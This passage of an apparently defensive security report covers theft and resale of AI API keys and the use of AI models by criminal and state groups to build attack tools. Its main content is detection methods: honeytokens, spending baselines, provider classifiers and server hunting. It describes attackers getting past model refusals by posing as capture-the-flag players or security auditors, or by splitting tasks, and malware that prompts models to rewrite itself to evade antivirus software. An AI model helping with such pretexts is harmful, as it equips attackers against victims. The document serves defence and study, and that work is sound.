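500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

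This was a hypothetical worst case, but real bills have since exceeded it. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, its incident-response business. The Hacker News quotes Google as saying it has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

The trade grew quickly after the first report. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* recorded a tenfold increase in requests to models during July 2024. By early 2026 the security company Pillar had found an organised resale business, which *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) divides into three parts. Bots scanned the internet for exposed AI systems. A second set of machines tested what the bots had found, on average two to eight hours after the scans. A marketplace sold access to models from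 more than 30 providers at discounts of 40 to 60 per cent.

Pillar's evidence comes from honeypots, decoy systems that record whoever tries to use them. They logged 35,000 attack sessions in December and January, but that figure does not show how many keys were stolen or how many sales were made. The campaign mostly looked for AI servers that their owners had left open without a password. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign with other aims. Pillar calls all unauthorised use of AI systems LLMjacking, and Sysdig has widened its definition to include exposed servers, so figures from different years may not cover the same activity.

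Two findings from 2026 suggest that demand for stolen accounts has risen sharply. Kasada, which sells protection against bots, says that sales of paid AI accounts on the criminal markets it monitors rose from six a day to 3,845 in the first quarter. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that average marketplace prices for credentials to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro had more than doubled during the year.

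Both figures are hard to interpret. Kasada says supply was essentially flat, which would mean that nearly everything on offer had gone unsold before sales rose 640-fold. A few bulk buyers could also explain much of the increase. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* notes that AI companies are raising their own prices, which may explain part of the price rise. Still, growing demand from criminals would be expected to raise both prices and sales.

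The trade in stolen AI access has also become more specialised. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has begun to see some groups steal access and others resell it through gateways it calls "LLM Mixers". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that UNC6780, a group that compromises software packages, collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

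One reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the reseller left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. Buyers may be planning attacks or may only want a cheap chatbot, so the existence of this market doesn't show how much of it supports attack preparation.

### Four thefts and their uses

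Anthropic's September cases include four in which attackers used stolen credentials to prepare or run attacks, or stole them to sell to others who might do the same. Anthropic labels each actor with "GTG" (Generative Threat Group) and a number.

GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, ran a month-long campaign using exposed AI keys. The hacktivist's scanner looked for keys in public software containers and tested each one it found. A local proxy then rotated requests among the working keys, which mixed the hacktivist's traffic with that of the keys' owners. The hacktivist targeted 42 European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14. Each owner could see only the requests made with its own key, and would have had little reason to connect them with a break-in at a political party.

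GTG-50014 is a loose set of criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets programmers had left in the code. In several break-ins, the criminals also obtained a target's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity company and worked on a shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic doesn't say when the key's owner discovered the misuse. If the owner had spotted it on the first day, the retail chain might not have been compromised.

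GTG-50020, the actor who stole from an AI vendor's testing environment, took the vendor's production keys first and used them at once, so the owner had no time to discover the theft before that. Defenders had a better opportunity during the actor's later four-day campaign against about thirty AI companies. The actor repeated one successful route with small changes, so a detailed warning from the first victim could have helped the others.

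GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The software it had customers install also copied their Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. A customer who tested the service would have received plausible answers and might have noticed only that they were worse than expected.

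Anthropic says that GTG-50014 and GTG-50020 stole the keys from its customers' systems, not its own. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the methods it describes. It also means that customers have to do much of the detection.

### Limiting a key before anyone steals it

An owner should first list its keys and record, for each one, the program that uses it, the person responsible, the models the program calls, the servers it runs on and everyone who holds a copy of the key. GTG-50014's thefts show why the list should include suppliers. It should also cover cloud accounts that nobody uses for AI, because in several of Google's cases, according to Sugue, attackers turned on AI services that the victim had never used.

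Next, the owner searches for keys that have already leaked. Anthropic lists public code, mobile apps, containers, websites and chatbots among the places where attackers look. The owner can search the same places, along with older versions of its code, because a key deleted from the current version usually remains in the history. The search also finds harmless sample keys from documentation. But if a working key has been public for even a day, the owner should assume that somebody copied it and revoke it as well as delete it.

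The third step is to narrow what each key can do. A customer-service program may need only one model, and it does not need to create users or switch on other services. Red Sky Alliance describes a leaked key that had full administrative rights over a cloud account. The thief created a new user, subscribed to one or more models and ran them at the victim's expense. A narrower key would have stopped the thief from creating the user, and the log would have recorded the refused request.

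Kirk recommends that owners also accept a key only from a known range of network addresses. This stops a thief who copies the key and uses it elsewhere, but not one who has taken over a machine inside the range. It is also awkward for staff who travel or work from home.

Defenders can also set spending limits. Without them, the first sign of theft may be the bill, as it was for a software architect Kirk describes, who found an unexplained charge of $25,000. An alert can give earlier warning, but someone has to read it. If a thief is spending $100,000 a day, or nearly $4,200 an hour, an alert that arrives at 2 a.m. and goes unread until 9 a.m. leaves time for about $29,000 in charges. A hard limit of $1,000 a day would stop the same thief in about 15 minutes.

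It would also stop the owner's program, so a thief who only wanted to cause trouble could shut down the company's customer service by using up its allowance. Separate limits for each key confine the damage to one program. Attackers can try to get around these limits too. Sugue describes one who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts (accounts for programs) while watching the victim's billing page to see how much each had cost. A limit on the whole cloud account would still apply to that attacker.

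### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a decoy credential that raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. The owner creates a key that no program needs, gives it no useful permissions and leaves it where a thief would look, such as in a private code repository or a configuration file. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so the owner can detect misuse without knowing what normal use looks like.

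Honeytokens are well suited to detecting this kind of theft because attackers test what they steal. Anthropic found that GTG-50014's affiliates tested every credential before using or selling it, and the attackers in Brucato's case had a script to do this. If an intruder copies ten keys from a repository and one is a decoy, testing it may set off an alarm before the intruder has used the other nine to do harm. The owner then knows which repository the intruder has read and can revoke all the real keys in it.

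How much an alarm from a decoy key means depends on where the key is. Automated scanners will soon find and test a key in public code, so an alarm there shows only that the code is public. An alarm from a key in a private repository suggests a break-in, but the cause might also be the company's own security software, which may test the keys it finds, or a new programmer who copied the wrong line. The owner can rule these out fairly quickly by checking which machine made the request.

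A decoy won't help if the thief never comes across it. GTG-50021's customers handed over their credentials from their own computers, and GTG-50014 obtained keys from suppliers. An owner can store a decoy beside the real key at a supplier only if the supplier agrees. Careful thieves may also recognise decoys or use only keys they have seen a program use.

### Warning signs in the owner's cloud account

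Attackers who get into a company's cloud account often have to set up AI services before they can use them. Mitchell describes a case from Google in which an attacker got into a victim's cloud account through an exposed GitHub personal access token, a secret that lets a program act for a user on the code-sharing site. The attacker switched on AI services, installed software for reaching models, started new virtual machines and asked for a larger quota of graphics processors. The cloud's administrative logs would normally record most of these actions, some before the expensive use began.

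A company starting a legitimate AI project might take the same steps in the same order, and each signal below has at least one innocent explanation.

| Signal | Why an attacker causes it | Innocent event that looks the same | What helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models run in a new region | Each region may have its own quota | A busy service moves traffic elsewhere, or a new model is available only there | A matching change in the program's settings |
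| Requests for an unfamiliar model | The thief or a buyer wants a more capable one | A developer tries a new release, or the provider retires an old model | Whether the key's owner expected it |
| Sudden quota request | The existing limit restricts use or resale | A product launch or a large backlog of documents | A named employee who can explain the request |
| Newly enabled AI service | The account had no AI service to steal | A team starts a trial without telling the security staff | An approval record, and whether new users or keys appeared at about the same time |
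| Tiny or failed requests | The thief is testing a credential | A monitoring program checks that the service works, or a programmer makes a mistake | Whether the same credential also tries other services |
| Someone checks the logging settings | The thief wants to know whether the owner records prompts | An auditor or compliance program does a routine check | Whether that credential normally makes such checks |

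The region in the first row is where the cloud company runs the model. Requests from a new country are a different signal, and the innocent explanation is usually an employee travelling or using a VPN.

A newly enabled AI service is probably the most useful of these signals in an account that has never used AI. Sugue reports that Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. To follow that advice, security staff need to know which activations are authorised. A company with no plans to use AI in an account can block activation there, and then even a failed attempt is worth following up.

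Thieves' tests of stolen keys are harder to catch. Sysdig published a rule that detects the error produced by the invalid request in Brucato's case. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a group in Google's November report that tested stolen keys with valid requests for a single token of output, the smallest answer a model can give. Those requests don't produce that error, so Sysdig's rule would miss them. David says the victim's detection tools also missed them.

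Owners also have to decide how much to record. Brucato found that the standard log on Amazon's cloud recorded calls to a model but not the prompts or answers. The owner had to turn on a separate log for those. The attackers checked whether this separate log was on, and the developers of the reverse-proxy software Brucato identified said the software would not use Amazon keys with logging enabled. Full logging may therefore deter some resellers as well as provide evidence. But the owner then has to protect a large store of prompts from its staff and customers, which may be worth stealing.

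### A usage baseline and the theft it misses

A usage baseline is a record of how a key normally behaves, against which the owner compares new activity. Suppose that a travel company uses one key for its customer-service program. The company is invented. Over several months the program has cost an average of $400 a day, with a standard deviation of $60 (a measure of how much the daily figure varies). The company sets its alarm three standard deviations above the average:

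$400 + 3 × $60 = $580

If daily costs follow a bell curve, ordinary variation will set off this alarm on about one day in 740. A thief spending $100,000 a day will set it off within nine minutes if the company adds up its costs continuously. Counting requests can work just as well for a theft on this scale. According to Sugue, one attacker in Google's report made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 a second.

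If the thief spends only $30 a day, the average rises to $430, still $150 below the alarm threshold. The chance of crossing the threshold is then about 0.6 per cent on any one day. The thief could use the key for three weeks, as long as GTG-50014's affiliates used theirs, with about a 12 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. If the alarm does go off, the company sees a day that cost slightly more than $580 and may well attribute it to a busy weekend.

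The theft costs this company only $630 over the three weeks. But a thief who has 50 such keys, and rotates requests among them as GTG-50029 did, gets $1,500 worth of use a day without costing any one owner enough to prompt an investigation.

Averaging over a longer period helps a little. If daily costs are independent, their 30-day average has a standard deviation of only about $11, so the company could set a second alarm at $433. The thief raises the expected average to $430, which gives the company about a 40 per cent chance of noticing at the end of the month. However, the same alarm would go off if the company's business grew by 10 per cent. And if the company recalculates its baseline from the latest month, the thief's $30 a day becomes part of normal use.

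Monitoring parts of the activity separately usually works better than watching the total. Suppose the program normally costs $10 between midnight and six in the morning, with a standard deviation of $4. An alarm for those hours would go off at $22. If the thief spends the whole $30 during the night, the cost reaches about $40 and the company finds out on the first day. If the thief spreads the $30 evenly over 24 hours, the cost for those six hours is only about $17.50, and the theft again goes undetected. The company can also divide its records by model, by network address or by the part of the program that made the request. Each division adds another habit for the thief to imitate, but also another source of false alarms.

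Keys used by predictable programs are the easiest to protect this way. The travel company's program always sends its requests from the same two servers and begins them with the same instructions, so a single request that breaks either pattern is suspicious, however little it costs. A programmer's key is much harder to protect because the programmer may try three models in an afternoon, work from a train and leave an AI agent running all night.

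### Revoking the credential

Once the owner is confident that a key has been stolen, it creates a replacement for the legitimate program and then revokes the stolen key. If the thief is spending quickly, the owner has to revoke the key first, even though the program will stop working until the replacement is in place. An up-to-date inventory shortens the interruption because the owner knows where to install the new key.

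Owners need to detect a stolen key quickly to limit the damage as well as the bill. Anthropic describes a break-in where GTG-50014's affiliates used a single stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours. An owner who reviews alarms once a day would usually be too late to stop an attack that fast. Okta says some model providers have detected abuse themselves, logged out the affected users and removed the stored payment cards. This limits the loss, but a provider that flags an honest customer by mistake would lock that customer out too.

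Revoking a stolen key may not remove the thief. GTG-50014's affiliates created new keys and forged login sessions in victims' accounts so they could keep using the accounts after the owners replaced the original credentials. The owner therefore has to look for every user, key and service added since the theft and check who created it. For a hijacked personal account, the provider or the owner must end all active sessions as well as change the password, because a session token may remain valid after the change.

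The owner also has to find out how the credential leaked. In a scheme similar to GTG-50021's, malware stayed on the victim's computer and sent the attacker the new session each time the victim logged back in. A customer in that position has to clean the computer, or use a different one, before creating a new key or logging in again.

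## Recognising attack tools while they are being built

The owner of a stolen API key may notice that someone else is using it, but usually learns little about what the thief is making. The model provider can see much more, because an attacker who writes malware with a commercial model sends the provider the requests, draft code, error messages and corrections, often over several days. If the attacker switches to an open-weight model, the provider stops receiving this material, and other defenders then have to wait for a copy of the finished tool.

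### From one request to many sessions

Single requests are the hardest to judge. The group that attacked the freight company wanted a program that copies saved passwords, but an honest developer of a password manager needs similar code to import a customer's passwords from a browser. Attackers can also divide a job into parts that each look harmless. CyberScoop reports that hackers did this with Claude in 2025 and told the model they were doing a legitimate security audit.

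The provider can learn more from a whole session because it shows the requests in order. If the freight group first asks how to read saved passwords, then how to send them to a remote server, then how to hide the program from the computer's user, the password-manager explanation no longer fits. In a case that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in November 2025, an attacker's second request looked suspicious mainly because of the first. The attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a contest in which people break into practice systems, and got useful help.

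Drafts can also expose the attacker's infrastructure. An Iranian state group, Temp.Zagros, posed as a student with a university project and asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the domain of the group's command-and-control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

When an attacker uses an AI agent, the provider can also see tool calls, which are the agent's instructions to other programs such as a code editor or a network scanner. The results normally go back to the model, so the provider sees what the agent does as well as what the user asks for. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2026 that attackers increasingly deploy teams of autonomous agents, so these records are becoming more important.

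Agents also load saved instructions, such as skills and memory files, and the provider receives that text whenever the model reads it. If the same file appears in several accounts, they may be connected. Anthropic found that some influence operations reused the same instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A popular public file is much weaker evidence. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers experimenting with a public Claude skill that draws on more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports, which an honest researcher might find just as useful.

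Shared fragments of code can also connect sessions. An attacker who splits a tool among ten accounts eventually has to make the pieces work together, so the same unusual function name or error message may appear in several accounts. To find such matches, the provider has to store and compare its customers' sessions, and many companies would rather it did not do that with their unpublished code.

### Two groups that automated the work

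Anthropic's September cases include two groups whose agents did much of the tool-building. The first, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, was a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. The group's agents looked for zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker) and kept working while the operators were away.

One of the group's workflows examined network appliances, such as the devices that connect offices to the internet, and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not say how many were real, but the wider effort produced working exploits (code that uses a vulnerability) for several families of appliance. The group also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory.

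This work left a distinctive record because the agents called a decompiler thousands of times, in long runs that dominated the group's activity. A decompiler turns finished software back into something like its source code. The agents also saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could continue from the last. An investigator would learn far more about the group's aims from one of those files than from the decompiler calls.

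GTG-20006, an espionage group resembling Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Its toolkit included two families of Windows malware, a kit for attacking phones, a password stealer, a phishing platform and a console for managing hijacked accounts. The human operator intervened mainly to edit the skills that directed the agents. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

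Anthropic argues that this kind of automation reverses an old advantage for defenders. Responding to a new detection rule used to take attackers days of work, but an agent can now, "at least in theory", change the malware faster than defenders can write rules. Some outside evidence about the pace comes from the security company ReversingLabs, which received five builds of one of the group's stagers, small programs that fetch the main malware, in 25 days. Each build had a different hash, so blocking them by hash would have required five entries.

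Those five builds all had different hashes, but ReversingLabs found only two variants of the code when it compared them using fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when files are similar. A rule that recognised the shared code might therefore have needed only one update, while a list of hashes needed four. ReversingLabs, which sells malware analysis, says it cannot tell from its data whether AI made the builds. A human programmer could also have produced one build every five days, although there may have been more builds than the company received.

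The rebuilding loop is easier for the model provider to notice. If the agents use the provider's model to change the malware, each new version that evades a security product adds another round of checking and rewriting to the provider's records. Honest developers sometimes check their programs against security products too, because these products raise false alarms. But they can ask the security company to correct the mistake, and have little reason to disguise their programs repeatedly.

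Anthropic did not stop either group during preparation. GTG-20006 had already copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. GTG-10007 had targeted about fifty organisations, taken students' personal data from an education company and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic's account doesn't give the date the company first noticed either group, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the harm came afterwards.

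### How classifiers and investigators divide the work

Providers have too much traffic for people to read, so they use classifiers, automated systems that score a message or session for signs of a particular kind of misuse. A high score may block the answer or mark the session for review. Human investigators then work out what the user is trying to do, which other accounts are involved and whom to warn.

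Suppose that a provider handles five million coding sessions a day and its classifier flags one in a thousand. That leaves 5,000 sessions to review. If each takes half an hour, twenty investigators working eight-hour days can review only 320:

20 investigators × 16 sessions = 320 sessions a day

The provider can raise the threshold, but then it misses more attackers. It can also group related sessions before anyone reads them. If one operator is behind 300 of the flagged sessions, an investigator can treat them as a single case, which often makes them easier to understand.

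Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company's Threat Intelligence team, which also helps improve its safeguards, investigated the Chinese state-sponsored group that had posed as security auditors. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

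Banning the first account as soon as it is found interrupts the work but also warns the attacker, who may switch to accounts the provider has not yet found. Waiting may let the provider discover more accounts and victims, but the attacker keeps building in the meantime. The case for waiting is weakest when the tool is nearly ready or the attacker is already inside someone's network.

Investigators' findings can improve the classifiers. One person in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expected the operator to return after the ban, so it built detections around the operator's habits. It also added monitoring after banning GTG-10007. These detections should work well against an attacker who repeats old habits, but less well against someone the provider has never investigated.

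Google has stopped at least one attack tool before anyone could use it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an allegedly China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design a system that would carry out the early steps of a break-in by itself. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved while the group was still trying to build the system. This is good evidence that a provider can detect attack tools early, but nobody outside Google knows how many similar projects it missed. Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) notes that Anthropic's September report also gives no broader figures for the misuse the company detects.

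### Why security research looks the same

Security researchers also search for unknown vulnerabilities, write exploits to prove that they exist and study how malware avoids detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that the supposed capture-the-flag player's questions would have been harmless if a real player had asked them.

Defenders can't identify an attacker from the volume of prompts alone either. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check sample exploits. A company with thousands of security updates to install might automate much the same work to decide which ones are urgent.

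An account holder's career can also be consistent with either legitimate security work or an attack. One of the students in GTG-10007 had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was being interviewed for an offensive role at another. In a separate case, an attacker whom Anthropic connects with ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties (payments for reporting vulnerabilities) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had robbed. If that is true, a provider that checked only whether this person did genuine security research would have found that they did.

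The difference between an attacker and a legitimate researcher is usually whether the target's owner has given permission, and the provider can rarely tell. GTG-10007 tested its exploits on laboratory copies of the products, as a careful researcher would. Its intentions became much clearer when Anthropic saw it try to exploit the same kinds of appliance at several government organisations. By then the group had moved from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

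Providers can reduce the uncertainty by vetting researchers in advance and giving them wider access. This helps researchers whose requests would otherwise set off a classifier, but it also creates accounts worth stealing. Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through such trusted access programmes.

### Traces in the finished tool

Defenders can examine a tool for signs of how it was made. MITRE's *Detection of Develop Capabilities* (2025) recommends checking which compiler turned the code into a program, what debugging information remains and whether the code resembles earlier malware. It also recommends searching malware collections for related samples. All of this requires a copy of the tool, perhaps from a victim or from the server that delivers it.

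AI can leave its own traces in attack tools. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that it believed had been developed with AI. Several prominent criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

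Google had high confidence that a model had helped, although it did not think the model was Gemini. The script had detailed help menus and many explanatory comments like those in a programming lesson. It also included a made-up score for the flaw on CVSS, the standard scale for rating how severe a vulnerability is. A person might also estimate a score, so the score alone would be weak evidence. The type of flaw was some evidence too, because it was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which language models are good at noticing and traditional scanners often miss.

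Two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contain large amounts of code that does nothing useful. Google thinks the attackers used a language model to write this filler so that the malware would look harmless. In CANFAIL, comments label the blocks that the program does not use. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, although its purpose is to download other malware. An analyst could search for comments like CANFAIL's, but an attacker could delete them in seconds.

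A tool's configuration can reveal its purpose more reliably than the style of its code. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to help develop a program for managing a fleet of devices. The program could pass traffic through up to three devices in turn, whereas a VPN usually uses one, and it supported home routers and mobile Wi-Fi units. Google concluded that the group was probably building a network to hide the source of its attacks. The three-device setting suggests an anonymity network but doesn't show that the network is criminal, since the public Tor network also normally uses three relays and has many lawful users. Google was suspicious partly because it knew the user was APT27.

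### What AI-like code can show

These cases make it tempting to treat code that looks machine-written as a warning sign. But honest programmers use the same models, and their code has the same tidy comments and help menus. Suppose that a company examines a million scripts, of which 1,000 are malicious, and that 90 per cent of the malicious scripts and 60 per cent of the others look AI-written. All these numbers are invented. The share of AI-looking scripts that are malicious is then:

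900 ÷ (900 + 599,400) ≈ 0.15 per cent

Knowing that a script looked AI-written barely changed the 0.1 per cent chance that it was malicious. A rule that flagged every AI-looking script would therefore produce about 666 false alarms for each malicious script it caught.

In the zero-day case, the evidence of malice was the criminals' plan and the exploit's ability to bypass a login check. The comments and the invented score helped Google work out how the criminals had made the exploit. With other tools, such signs are less certain evidence of how the code was made, because a programmer may write tutorial-style comments by hand, copy them from a textbook or ask a model to tidy up code that a human wrote. Attackers can also remove the signs. Anthropic found people behind influence operations asking Claude to make their articles sound less machine-written, and a malware author can do the same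 with code.

Style is also a poor guide to who wrote a tool. Two unrelated attackers who use the same model may produce code with the same layout and similar comments, so an analyst who groups malware by style may attribute both tools to one author. Unusual mistakes, reused encryption keys and shared servers are better evidence of a connection.

The quality of a tool has also become a weaker sign of who is behind an attack. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) explains that investigators long treated sophisticated operations as a sign of state backing and crude ones as the work of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic now says that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", citing campaigns by a lone hacktivist, loosely connected criminals and a state espionage group that would all have needed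 many skilled people a year earlier.

Anthropic's cases support this claim, but Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they are not typical. In June 2026, a researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that many AI-generated exploits and malware samples found in real use were not very good. So access to AI does not make every attacker skilled. It is safer to conclude that analysts should no longer infer state backing from a well-made tool. Anthropic based its attribution of GTG-20006 on the group's targets and methods, a Russian-speaking operator, and the match with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard.

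### Prompts and keys inside malware

Some malware contacts a language model while it runs. To do this, it usually has to carry a prompt and an API key, and analysts can search for both in a collection of suspicious files.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found the PROMPTFLUX malware in June 2025, while its author was apparently still developing it. Some functions were switched off, and it could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. PROMPTFLUX prompted Gemini to rewrite its code to avoid antivirus software, and one version was meant to do so every hour. Each rewrite would have changed the file's hash, but the new copy had to keep the API key and the instructions for the next rewrite, so a search for those could have matched many copies. Google disabled the assets connected with the malware.

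A key embedded in malware can lead defenders to the account that pays for the model, but not necessarily to the attacker. PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28 used against Ukraine, probably relied on stolen tokens to reach a model through Hugging Face. Revoking such a token stops the malware from using the model, at least until the attacker supplies another. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the operators of the Android malware PROMPTSPY can replace its Gemini keys and other connection details remotely, without reinstalling it. But its main prompt is built into the program, so analysts can still search for that.

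Searching only for keys would flag many legitimate programs, because their developers also leave keys in the code. It would also miss malware that needs no key, such as QUIETVAULT, which steals developers' credentials and then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more.

Prompts are usually more informative because they show what the program uses the model for. A request to collect documents from a user's folders is suspicious in a program presented as an image generator, as PROMPTSTEAL was. But a suspicious prompt may also come from a researcher's demonstration. Google lists PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that uses a model to write its scripts, as a proof of concept. Attackers can also encrypt a prompt inside the file so that a simple text search misses it, but the program still has to send the model a readable version.

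### When no provider can watch

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that users can alter open-weight models and run them privately. An attacker who runs one privately sends no prompts to the company that made it, so the company has no session to classify and no account to ban.

SiliconANGLE reports that Google observed attackers, suspected to be UNC6508, installing open-weight models in cloud accounts they had broken into. This kept their prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial models and let them use the victims' computing power. UNC6508, an allegedly Chinese group, has spent years targeting academic, medical and military research institutions.

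UNC6508 was running the model in somebody else's cloud, so the owner might notice new graphics processors, the download of a very large model file or an unfamiliar program running for days. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* says detection depended more heavily on the victim's own cloud security. That is not very reassuring, since the group had previously kept access to some research networks for more than a year. If the group had used its own hardware, even the victim could not have seen the model running.

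Open-weight models are already good enough for much of this work. Lawfare describes a hacker who gave commercial models vague instructions and let them fill in the technical details. It argues that the same person could now get similar results from Qwen 3.6, which can run locally, and that users can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Axios quotes an analyst at the security company Halcyon who says attackers can use GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, to build their own versions of tools they used to buy from criminals.

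Some attackers still depend on commercial providers even when they appear not to. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a criminal service that its sellers advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed, so the providers of those models could have seen some of its customers' requests. Continuing demand for stolen accounts suggests that many criminals prefer commercial models, whether for their quality or ease of use. Providers are most likely to keep seeing attackers who need the strongest models, and to stop seeing those whose malware an older, downloadable model can write.

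## Finding attack servers, domains and control consoles

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware can avoid every model provider, but usually still needs servers on the public internet to deliver malware, direct compromised machines and collect what they send back. Other people can contact those servers too, so researchers can search for them, using the ones they already know to find more. Researchers call this infrastructure hunting. It needs no help from a victim or a model provider, and it can uncover a server before attackers use it against anyone.

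Hunting works best when many attackers use the same software. In 2026, a growing number of them began using free frameworks in which AI agents carry out much of a break-in. Each copy has a console, a web page where the operator directs the agents, and thousands of operators have left that page where anyone can load it.

### Starting from one server

Analysts start a hunt with a server or domain they are almost sure belongs to an attacker, often because a victim's machine has contacted it. In early 2026, Amazon shared the address of a server that an attacker using AI had used to target FortiGate devices, which many companies use as firewalls. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, from the internet traffic monitoring company Team Cymru, describes how the company's analysts used that address to find twenty more.

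The analysts first looked for a feature that other servers might share. Stored scan data showed that Amazon's server had sent a banner (a short text that a program sends to whoever connects) containing the name CyberStrikeAI. CyberStrikeAI is an open-source platform that connects AI agents to more than 100 security tools for penetration testing, in which a company has people break into its own systems to find weaknesses. The name makes a good fingerprint (a feature or combination of features that scanners use to recognise the same software on different servers) because hardly any other program would send it.

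The analysts then searched for the same banner at other addresses. Between 20 January and 26 February they found 21 addresses, including the first, and 16 of them were in mainland China, Singapore or Hong Kong.

Next, a hunter has to remove the innocent matches, which is harder because a banner identifies the software but not its user. Team Cymru had traffic records of Amazon's server contacting a FortiGate device, but describes no such traffic for the other twenty. It advised security teams to monitor for all 21 addresses. Monitoring does little harm if some belong to honest penetration testers, but a complaint to the hosting company might get a tester's server shut down.

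Finally, the hunter repeats the search to catch new servers. Ten of the 21 addresses, including Amazon's, last appeared in Team Cymru's data on or before 12 February, two weeks before the study ended. A company that loaded the finished list into its firewall would have been blocking many servers that no longer appeared in the data.

### What each record shows, and when

Banners come from internet scans, but hunters also use several other records, which pick up a new server or domain at different times.

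| Record | What it contains | When something new appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registrations | The date, the registrar that sold the domain and the servers that direct its visitors | Within about a day for .com and similar domains | Many country domains; servers with no domain |
| Certificate logs | Domain names and the time of issue | Usually within minutes, at most about a day after issue | Servers with a home-made certificate or none |
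| Internet scans | Open ports, software, certificates, page content and icons | Hours to weeks after the server starts answering | Servers behind a firewall; rarely scanned ports |
| Passive DNS (records of past domain lookups) | The addresses to which a domain has pointed | When somebody on a monitored network looks the domain up | Domains that nobody has looked up |
| Traffic records | Which addresses exchanged data, when and how much | When the server contacts somebody across a monitored network | The content of the traffic; other networks |

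Since 2018, most registrars have hidden domain owners' names in registration records to comply with European privacy law, so hunters now rely mainly on dates, registrars and technical settings.

A certificate proves to a browser that a website controls its domain name. The main browsers expect issuers to record each certificate in a public log, so an attacker who gets an ordinary certificate for a phishing site also publishes the site's domain name, often before the site has any content. But issuers log millions of certificates a day, so defenders need something to search for, such as a misspelling of a bank's name. A search like that might have missed the invented group that robbed the freight company, because its domain name might not have contained any such clue.

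Scans take longer because there is so much to check. The older form of internet address allows about 4.3 billion addresses, each with 65,536 numbered ports on which a program can accept connections:

4.3 billion × 65,536 ≈ 280 trillion combinations

Scanners therefore check common ports often and the rest much less often. There are far too many addresses in the newer form, IPv6, to try them all, so scanners usually need a hint that a particular one is in use. One of Team Cymru's 21 servers had an IPv6 address. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the main services, which has collected scan data continually since 2015.

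Traffic records give the strongest evidence of an attack but usually the latest, since a server that has contacted nobody leaves no traffic.

### Three counts of one kind of tool

ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework, has been the largest test for hunters so far. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it in late July 2026. The user connects a language model, and ARTEX creates agents that specialise in different parts of a break-in.

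In early October the security company CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions. Microsoft later connected it with Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, which had compromised customers of the software provider ConnectWise. The developer took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October and said that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". In *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) reports speaking to several people who were still distributing ARTEX in November.

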